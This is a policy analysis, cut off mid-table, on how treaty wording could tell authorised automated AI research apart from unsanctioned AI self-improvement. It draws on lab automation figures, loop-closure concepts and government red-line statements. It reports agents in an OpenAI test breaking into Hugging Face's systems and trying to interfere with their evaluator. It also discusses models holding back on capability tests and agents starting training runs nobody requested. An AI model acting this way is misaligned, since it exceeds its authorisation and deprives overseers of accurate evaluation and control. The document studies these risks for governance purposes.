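# Separating Permitted AI-Driven AI Research from Prohibited Self-Improvement in Treaty Language

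## Automated AI research and self-improvement: what the terms mean

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI, such as writing training code, running experiments or choosing what to try next. Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. The overlap between the two complicates any proposal for an international ban on AI self-improvement. Laboratories already automate much of their research, governments want to keep some of that automation, and no treaty in force separates permitted automation from prohibited self-improvement.

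Suppose a researcher at an AI laboratory tells a group of agents to improve a training recipe, the set of data, settings and methods the laboratory uses to train its models. (An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster.) The agents propose changes, test them overnight on small models and return the version that scored best. Now suppose another agent on the same cluster, assigned an unrelated task, starts a training run that nobody requested and produces a new model. A treaty meant to ban only the unrequested run must be worded so that it still permits the researcher's project.

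In both cases the agents may be writing the same kind of code for the same chips. The cases differ in whether a person requested the work, so a drafter has to define what counts as a request. The prohibited conduct is called unsanctioned self-improvement, which means an AI system modifying itself or training a successor without the human authorisation that the rule requires. A successor is a new or modified model produced wholly or partly by an earlier one. Authorisation is a recorded decision by an accountable person or body to permit a specified piece of automated AI research.

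### How laboratories build a frontier model, and what agents do

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Developing one starts with experiments in which researchers train small, cheap models that differ in one respect, such as the mix of data or a detail of the network's design, and keep the changes that seem likely to improve the full-size model. The main training run then sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This run occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. Shorter training runs then adjust the parameters so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and solves problems whose answers a program can check. During evaluation, staff and outside testers measure what the model can do and how it misbehaves. Release makes the model available to customers.

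*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that laboratories use models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra internally before the public can. Rules that take effect only at release do not cover research the models do before then.

The research group Epoch AI published a list of more than sixty AI development tasks with its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It considered sorting them by pre-training (the main run), post-training (the later training) and inference (running the finished model). It decided against this, partly because tasks such as writing experiment code occur at every stage and partly because real training does not divide neatly into these stages. A treaty's definition of "the training run" therefore has to cover every computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, including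 those that come after its first training.

Agents now do much of the experimental work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one test in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about its own automation. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

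A more loosely specified project had Claude agents work on the open question of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

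Agents' work on large training runs is closer to maintenance and repair. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an Anthropic engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two to three days. Claude also does some of the checking, as an automated reviewer that reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge.

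People still mostly choose the goals, but the gap between models and people has narrowed there too. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a session off course and showed various models the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. It preferred the proposals of Anthropic's best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. These results show that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's, because Anthropic chose moments where the human had done badly.

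### Two meanings of recursive self-improvement

In its older sense, self-improvement means that a single program rewrites itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design ever better systems and called the result an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote of a "seed AI", whose changes to itself increase its ability to improve, not just its performance on some task. The strictest version is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after formally proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

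Some existing systems modify themselves in more modest ways. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the word "harness" for everything around a model that turns it into an agent: its prompts, tools, stored memories and the code that coordinates them. An agent can edit its own harness, and they regard this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. Even saving a note on how to handle an awkward file format counts as such an edit. Read literally, a clause against any AI system "modifying itself" would therefore outlaw a lot of ordinary software.

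In the current meaning, self-improvement is the improvement of a research organisation in which models help to build their successors. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple model of this. Better AI makes research more productive, and after a delay τ the extra productivity leads to better AI. If the potential gain from one turn of this cycle is *a*, only a fraction χ of it, the "operational closure", gets through the whole development pipeline, so the gain that returns is χ × *a*. For example, if agents' ideas could raise a laboratory's research productivity by 40%, but only a quarter of the benefit gets through testing and into the next model, the cycle returns a gain of 10%.

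χ does not measure the absence of people, so closure can be high in a laboratory where humans play a substantial part, provided they evaluate and integrate the agents' contributions efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous workflow whose outputs keep failing their tests. A treaty rule that requires a human at every step may therefore hardly slow the cycle if the humans work quickly.

Anthropic alone has used "recursive self-improvement" for two different thresholds. Its essay reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote in a passage quoted by Bodkin and colleagues that "it is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". A ban based on Amodei's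 definition would stop a large part of the company's daily work, while one based on the essay's definition would stop nothing that Anthropic was doing when it wrote the essay.

Academic usage is looser still. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 114 studies that built and tested a loop in which an AI system's outputs, evaluations or experience lead to changes that the system keeps. In 90 of them, the researchers called their own loop or system recursive self-improvement. If a treaty used the phrase without defining it, each state could choose the reading that suited it.

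### Loop closure

Chen and colleagues replace the single label with two questions. The first question is what the system improves: its behaviour once in use (393 of the papers), its parameters through further training (340), the evaluator used to judge what counts as an improvement (318), or the research process itself (139). The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The second question is who validates the improvement. The answer gives the degree of loop closure, which is how much of the cycle of proposing, running, judging and adopting an improvement happens without a human decision.

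They distinguish three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as when a programmer accepts or rejects an assistant's suggested code. With a human on the loop, an automatic check, such as a test suite or proof checker, measures success, and people audit the outcomes and decide on deployment. The Claude agents that worked on weak supervision, scored against a human-written rubric, fit this category best. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. An example would be an agent that rewrote its harness, scored the new version itself and continued with it.

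Nearly all the work in the survey has a human on the loop, and closed loops are rare in every category. This finding describes published research better than it describes company practice, which outsiders can observe only through what companies choose to publish, as Chen and colleagues warn. Closed loops are rare because of technical limits, not restraint. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse, so researchers went back to external checks, which worked better. Self-improvement has been strongest where formal proof checkers verify the results and weakest where a model judges its own work. Better automatic checks would weaken a technical reason for keeping people in the cycle.

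The survey's central distinction, between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement, also depends on the check. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator and tends to converge. Open-ended recursive self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or machinery used to improve it, so no external check constrains it. A coding agent that works until the tests pass is bounded, but one that may also rewrite the tests is moving toward open-ended self-improvement, where the safety concerns are concentrated.

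A treaty clause has to distinguish loop closure from authorisation, which are easy to confuse. A laboratory's director could authorise a fully closed loop to run for a month, with no human reviewing any of the changes. An agent could also start a training run that nobody authorised, and a researcher could find the result the next morning, inspect it and decide whether to adopt the new model. A ban on closed loops covers the director's order but may miss the agent's run, while a ban on unauthorised runs does the reverse.

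### How far automation has gone

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which rated its own research and development on a scale Epoch AI created in June 2026 for individual research tasks.

| Level | Label | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | People look things up or polish text with AI; the work itself stays the same |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
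| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic published its ratings on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on oversight and computing that it offered as metrics for the whole industry. As of August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, and more than 90% was rated "AI collaborates" or higher. None of it was fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*. Between 64% and 74% was therefore at level 3 ("AI collaborates"), where a human still directs the work closely. Epoch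 AI calls its scale quite subjective, and two honest raters could disagree about the border between levels 3 and 4, which depends on how closely someone is supervising.

The researcher's fleet from the opening cases belongs at level 4 because it takes a high-level request and a person approves its output. A treaty that prohibited everything above level 3 would have made about a quarter of Anthropic's research illegal by August 2026.

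The same drift is happening in coding. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a July 2026 post on the steps by which organisations adopt AI, written by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny put Anthropic on step 3 and "pushing toward 4". At step 4, the loop is fully closed and Claude itself starts most of the agents. The phrase "a training run nobody asked for" is hard to apply in such an organisation, because another agent may have asked for the run at the end of a chain of delegation that began with a person's vague request days earlier.

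Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 keynote in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of the company's new code is generated by AI and approved by engineers. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because it is a share of code, whereas Anthropic's is a rating of research work, most of which is broader than writing code.

A laboratory could also automate a large share of its work without speeding up progress. If each advance is harder to find than the last, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* calls frontier hardening, the laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace.

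METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that this estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other laboratories' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

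Readers cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one consequence: in August Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold, while its private report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's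 own early-warning threshold. After 11 weeks at the company, though without unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models, they still could not determine whether the models had crossed it.

### Has a system trained a successor unasked?

No public record documents such a case as of early December 2026. The capability seems incomplete. Globaia, summarising METR's assessment, reports that AI mainly helps researchers and cannot yet make major advances by itself in the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers speak of "signs of life". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told reporters in May 2026 that there was a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That forecast is about ability, since a model that was told to train its successor and did so would fulfil it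 without any unsanctioned act.

The lack of a known case is fairly good evidence that none has happened at frontier scale, because a large training run ties up chips that other people at the laboratory are waiting for, and they would probably notice. It is weaker evidence about small runs, because an agent that briefly retrains a small model during another task uses little computing power, and the organization using the agent has no general duty to report it.

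Agents have, however, exceeded their bounds in other ways. In July 2026, a group of agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to a Korean developers' forum (*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, 2026). A 22 July headline in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, called the hack accidental. Bodkin and colleagues count it among recent incidents with models that had not yet been released to the public. The intrusion had nothing to do with training a successor, but the agents took a serious step that OpenAI's authorisation of the test did not cover. An agent with access to a training cluster could overstep a research assignment in the same way.

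## What governments want to keep and what they want to prohibit

Governments have used orders, budgets and project lists to set out what they want AI to speed up. They have mostly described what they want to forbid in single sentences about "human control". A treaty drafter can therefore tell roughly what the main powers would refuse to give up, but has to infer what they would agree to ban.

### National programmes for AI-driven research

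The main American text is *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 24 November 2025. It requires the Department of Energy to build a computing platform where scientists can train large models on data from their own fields and run agents that test hypotheses and automate research. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) gives the aim as doubling scientific productivity within a decade.

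Sections of the order differ on whether the mission includes AI development itself. The opening section promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", but the section that sets up the mission is narrower and covers the application of AI to scientific discovery. The order names six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors and microelectronics. AI is not one of them, but the list is open-ended. The energy secretary had to propose at least 20 challenges, other agencies could add more, and the secretary updates the list every year. The government could therefore add automated AI research without a new order.

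Some automated AI research would fall inside the mission anyway. An agent that rewrites the training code of an enzyme-design model is developing AI, even if the scientists in charge care only about enzymes. The order contains no procedure for approving such work. Its safeguards cover cybersecurity, classified data, export controls and the vetting of platform users, but it does not require vetted users to get further permission before letting agents run experiments.

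The latest awards went mainly to natural science and engineering. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) listed twelve larger projects worth $159 million, which helped bring the first year's total to 297 projects. The twelve include a digital twin of a fusion device, a fivefold expansion of a database of RNA structures, and a system to design and run particle accelerators autonomously. One project is closer to AI development. Fermilab, a physics laboratory, will use AI to design microchips for extreme environments such as space. Similar methods could help design chips for training AI, and faster chips speed up AI development just as better training code does. A clause that protected "AI for science" would need to specify whether it covers chip design.

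China's counterpart is the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in August 2025. Science and technology come first among its six fields of application. The plan separately calls for more efficient ways of training and running models, but does not specify whether AI systems should do that work. Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory, explicitly names a "fully self-training" model as an aim. Taken literally, this would be a closed loop authorised by the company, so a ban on unsanctioned self-improvement would not stop it.

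Much of the research in these national programmes could continue under a strict limit on automated AI research if the limit applied only to general-purpose frontier models, but the leading laboratories' own work could not. The US government treats those laboratories' progress as a matter of national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US government is therefore likely to resist most strongly any limits on the automated research that a treaty on self-improvement would most need to regulate.

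### Statements about human control

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They represent the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Neither the United States nor China signed. The leaders declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

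They did not define direction, oversight or control. On an ordinary reading, direction means that people set the task, oversight means that they can see how the work is going, and control means that they can stop it. An agent that starts a training run nobody requested is acting without direction. A laboratory director who orders a closed loop to run for a month has given direction, and keeps control as long as someone can shut the cluster down, but may have given up oversight. Because the sentence requires all three, it could rule out both.

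But the sentence binds nobody, and the requests that follow are more modest. The leaders ask companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They ask governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They never mention self-improvement or automated AI research, and testing before deployment would not cover the research that models do inside laboratories before release. The capability thresholds are a better starting point for a treaty clause, since one of them could be the ability to carry out AI research without help, but the leaders did not specify any.

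The United States and China have discussed controlling AI mainly with each other. In May 2026 Trump said he had talked to Xi Jinping about "standard guardrails", though Gizmodo found the discussion so far broad and generic. By late September Trump's position had hardened. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. On the morning of 24 September, the day Xi visited the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. In China's account of the meeting, quoted by Stan (2026) in *'Always under human control'*, Xi instead proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control, and Trump supported closer cooperation.

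*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the September summit to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for incidents. Neither government has made clear what would count as an incident, so it is unclear whether the term would cover a laboratory's discovery of a model that nobody had asked for.

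The governments also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Researchers usually reserve that term for systems far more capable than people. Under the summit's usage, a clause against "super intelligence that improves itself" could cover a spam filter that retrains every night.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi repeated that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle it. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that China's official account does not describe any safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on. The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. The Chinese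 state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention this agreement, so the evidence for it so far is Bessent's statement.

If Bessent is right, the two governments have accepted in principle that some decisions need a person. Applying that principle to AI research would be harder, because a major military operation is rare and has a commander who can approve it, whereas AI agents may start hundreds of small experiments overnight. A similar rule for research would have to specify which of these experiments need a human decision.

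The UN has so far asked only for negotiations. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Guterres wants states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

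Guterres also said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". This principle goes further than the usual language about human control, because a laboratory could authorise and supervise every training run and still violate the principle by moving too fast. Xi's public statements and the leaders' Call contain no comparable limit on speed.

### Shared and rival interests

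The case for a narrow treaty rests on states' shared interest in preventing AI systems from improving themselves outside human control, which would put every state at risk, including the one where it happened. By contrast, when a government or company directs its AI systems to speed up research, the state that hosts them expects to gain. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) bases its proposal on the shared risk. Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering, argues that the two powers need "agreement on catastrophe" rather than broad agreement on values, because neither benefits from losing control of systems that can replicate themselves, evade oversight or accelerate the development of their own successors.

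A simple model with invented numbers shows why directed acceleration is harder to restrain. Suppose a state gains 10 points by being ahead and its rival loses 10. Each state would lose 1,000 points if control of AI were lost anywhere, and each state that accelerates raises the chance of that by half a percentage point. A state's decision to accelerate therefore adds an expected loss of 5 points for both. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if neither had accelerated.

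| Who accelerates | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | +5 | −15 |
| Both | −10 | −10 |

A and B each do better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does. Both therefore end up at −10, although both would prefer 0. According to Wagman, they can escape this trap only if each is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

An unrequested training run, by contrast, adds to the danger without giving the state an advantage it chose or can rely on, so the state appears to give up nothing by promising to forbid such runs. Bessent similarly said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That same week, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. If the agreement is real, it shows that two governments can agree on a point about human control while competing over nearly everything else.

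Keeping this promise can slow research, though. To prevent unrequested runs, a laboratory has to restrict what its agents can do on the cluster, keep records of who asked for what, and have people or monitors check them. A laboratory that skipped the checks would move faster, and its government might be tempted to ignore this. Some of the rivalry therefore returns, in a milder form, even though governments share an interest in preventing loss of control.

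A more serious objection is that research can escape human control even when people direct all of it. A laboratory might authorise agents to improve its training methods, get good results, and then give the next generation of agents larger tasks. As the work speeds up, the staff review less of it and understand less of what they approve. Eventually they might adopt a successor with a dangerous flaw that neither they nor their tests can detect, and the state would lose control of the result even though a person had signed off on every run.

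The likelihood of this is disputed, but some of the steps have already occurred. In the authorised OpenAI test that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face, the agents also tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, according to Wagman. Agents that interfered with the evaluation of a new model could mislead the people deciding whether to adopt it. The incident does not show that an authorised research programme would produce an uncontrollable successor, because the agents were attacking computers rather than designing models, and people discovered what they had done.

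Wagman's own proposal starts from both sides' shared interest in preventing a catastrophe, but it also goes further. Because action might come too late once a model can escape control, Wagman wants states to agree on early warning signs and to slow or pause specified development steps when these appear. The suggested signs include rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI systems do autonomously, attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual increases in computing. A laboratory could trigger the first sign just by successfully doing what its managers asked. Both sides would then have to limit the acceleration they want.

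States can probably agree separately to ban unsanctioned self-improvement, since they would give up little, but the ban would remove only part of the danger. It could still be worth having, because the records needed to show that someone had requested a training run would also show how much of the work AI was doing, which would help with any later limit on speed. The risk is that governments would treat this easy agreement as sufficient while their laboratories kept accelerating with full authorisation.

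### The case against any limit

Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that the United States is winning. On 26 September he told reporters that people who call for one want to halt American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", and promised that the country would not be "putting on brakes" (quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). A country that expects to stay ahead gives up more under a mutual limit than a rival that expects to stay behind. If the lead also helps protect the country from cyberattacks, as Bessent believes, slowing down would also make it less secure. If the other side cheats, the state that complied may not recover its position. By early October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026) and had instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

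But a lead is also useful in negotiations. In May, Lawder reported Bessent's view that there would be no talks with China on AI if China were ahead (*US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If Bessent is right, the United States can get better terms now than it could after China caught up. The argument for keeping the lead is therefore a reason to reject a one-sided pause, but a fairly weak reason to refuse an agreement that binds both countries and that both can verify.

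Trump also calls the fears a hoax and compares them to warnings about climate change. The comparison does not address what AI systems have done. A more careful sceptic could point out that nobody has documented a system training a successor unasked, and that rules written before the first case may prohibit the wrong thing. This is a good reason to define the prohibited act narrowly and make the definition easy to revise. It is a weaker reason to wait, since the first case at a leading laboratory might be serious. The Department of Justice is not an adequate substitute for a treaty either, because it can prosecute American companies under American law but cannot supervise a laboratory in Beijing.

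The most pointed objection is that the rules would benefit the companies asking for them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed legislation that includes a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has called this legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's established companies shape regulation for their own benefit. A company the size of Anthropic can afford compliance staff, outside evaluators and secure records, but the expense may ruin a small competitor. A company that already has a powerful model also has less to fear from a rule that delays the next one. Wagman, who supports limits, accepts that it is fair to ask whether the leading companies' safety concerns also serve their competitive interests.

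The charge is a reason to distrust the companies' drafting, but the danger may still be real, since a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary. A drafter can partly answer the charge by applying the duties only to the largest developers and giving those developers no power to authorise their competitors' research.

The same suspicion arises between states, where it is harder to dispel. A limit that slows every country equally preserves the current ranking, so China could see an American proposal for such a limit as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. American officials could suspect that China would sign, continue the restricted research in secret and catch up.

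## The wordings proposed so far and where they are ambiguous

Negotiators could start from four texts, published between March 2024 and September 2026, that call for restrictions on self-improvement. None is a draft treaty, and none defines "improve".

The oldest wording is in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which leading scientists from China and the West agreed on in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The statement proposes five red lines, or limits that AI should never cross, and lists self-replication and self-improvement first.

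The second text belongs to a campaign that began at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists more than 200 initial signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but did not propose any. The wording on self-improvement comes from the campaign's managers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, and not from the signatories. It appears in the frequently asked questions beneath their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a list they have since updated. They offer the wording as an example and add that the campaign does not focus on endorsing specific red lines.

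The same two organisations joined AI Safety Connect in a new appeal on 24 September 2026. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI).

The fourth text is a letter from Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Türk called for international red lines in a speech on 7 September (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026) and wrote to countries and AI developers a week later (The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026). Two advocacy groups say the letter includes an appeal on self-improvement, but they paraphrase it differently. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, says Türk urged countries to put pressure on companies. Brakel is policy director at the Future of Life Institute,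 a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. AI Safety Connect says Türk asked the companies directly. The UN's own news report, carried in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), lists incident reporting, verification of AI capabilities and human rights checks among his requests, but does not mention self-improvement. A drafter should therefore check the letter itself before relying on the wording of either paraphrase.

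| Text | What it restricts | When the restriction does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | AI systems "able to copy or improve" themselves | With "explicit human approval and assistance" |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, example in the FAQ | Developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" | With "explicit human authorization" |
| AI Safety Connect, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement, by an unstated amount | Once "it can be done safely" |
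| Türk, September 2026, as Brakel paraphrases him | Companies' "use of recursive self improvement", by an unstated amount | Once "the research to make it safe has been done" |

The campaigners credit their example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but it loosely copies the Beijing wording. They added "significantly", dropped "assistance" and left out a sentence about new systems. Each change would alter what a treaty allows.

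### An ability or an act

A ban on an act applies when something happens, such as the start of a training run. The Beijing scientists and the campaigners instead wrote bans on an ability, which a model may have but never use. The scientists used both forms in one list. Their red line on power-seeking limits the "actions" a system takes, while those on self-improvement and cyberattacks limit what it should "be able to" do.

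"Able" can mean that a model has the skill to train a successor, or that it has the opportunity to train one where it is running without anybody's approval. A highly skilled model with no access to a training cluster is able only in the first sense.

If "able" means skill, the ban covers the models that governments want to keep. An agent that can carry out a research project when a researcher asks can usually do so when nobody has asked, since the code and the chips are the same. A laboratory cannot remove the unwanted ability without losing the useful one. On this reading, the exception for human approval exempts almost nothing.

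If "able" means having the opportunity, the clause restricts access. Laboratories could keep skilled models as long as the agents' permissions did not let them launch training runs on their own. This rule is much more workable, but it is also stricter than it looks. In the opening case of the unrequested run, the laboratory would have broken the rule before the agent did anything, by leaving the cluster open to an agent with an unrelated task.

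The argument for banning an ability is that the ban applies before any harm. A ban on the act can be enforced only after the first violation, and finding the culprit will not help much if the successor has escaped its developers' control. The IDAIS scientists wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, and suggested rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. But it is far easier to show by testing that a model has a skill than that it lacks one. A failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time, or that the model held back. The scientists addressed the risk of models holding back with a separate red line against systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about the other four red lines. Whether a model has the opportunity to improve itself is easier to prove, because a laboratory can show an inspector which accounts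 may start a training run.

The two texts also differ in who breaks the rule. In the Beijing sentence, the offender is the AI system, which no court or treaty body can hold accountable. The campaigners' example prohibits "development and deployment", so the offender is whoever built or released the system. This suits a treaty better, since a state can promise to control its companies. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when they have already developed a prohibited system. A clause could avoid this problem by starting the developer's duty at the first test that finds the ability.

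### Approval, assistance and authorization

Beijing's wording, "approval and assistance", sets two conditions, while the campaigners' "authorization" sets one. A laboratory director who orders a month-long closed loop and then takes no part in it has authorised the work, which satisfies the campaigners' wording. Under Beijing's wording the loop is illegal, because the director approved it but arguably did not assist. The "fully self-training" model that Zhipu aims to build would have the same problem.

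"Assistance" is therefore the only word in the four texts that directly restricts loop closure. Unfortunately, the campaigners dropped it, but it is also the vaguest word in the Beijing sentence. It could include supplying chips and electricity, which happens in every training run, or it could require a person to take part in each change, which would make most overnight experiments illegal. The Claude agents that worked on weak supervision fall between these two readings, because people chose the problem but not the experiments. To keep the word, a drafter would have to list the steps at which a person must contribute.

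A smaller problem is the grammar of "without approval and assistance." The phrase most naturally means that both are necessary, but a hostile lawyer could argue that a system breaks the rule only when both are missing. A run that a technician helped with but nobody approved would then be legal. "Unless a human has both approved and assisted" removes the ambiguity.

Elsewhere in the same FAQ, the campaigners summarise the Beijing statement as restricting systems that can replicate or evolve "without human oversight". Oversight differs from approval, since a person can watch a run that nobody approved. These words also leave open whether a person's approval must be informed or can be a formality, which a definition of approval has to settle.

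### Which changes count as improving "itself"

People who use the term "recursive self-improvement" disagree about what is improving. Glenn (2026), in *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a set of slides for the UN General Assembly, describes a future stage, perhaps two to five years away, when AI can "re-write its own code". Fortune (2026) uses the term for AI systems that take over "meaningful parts" of designing and training their successors. A diplomat who had read only Glenn's slides might think that a ban would affect nobody for years, while one who had read only Fortune might conclude that it would affect the leading laboratories at once. Even Glenn's version is less distant than it sounds, because agents can already edit the code of the software that surrounds them.

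The word "itself" in a treaty could have at least four meanings. The narrowest is one particular set of model weights. A wider reading covers the model family, such as successive versions sold under one name. A third reading, wider still, covers any model from the same developer. The widest covers any successor, whoever makes it.

Four common techniques show how much depends on the choice:

- In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, on the answers of a larger one.
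- Synthetic training data is material that a model writes for use in training, for example thousands of practice problems for its replacement.
- An agent can edit the software around its model, such as its prompts, tools and stored instructions.
- A model can learn during use, either by saving notes or by updating its weights as it works.

| Meaning of "itself" | Distillation into a smaller model | Synthetic data for a replacement | Edits to surrounding software | Learning during use |
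|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the weights change |
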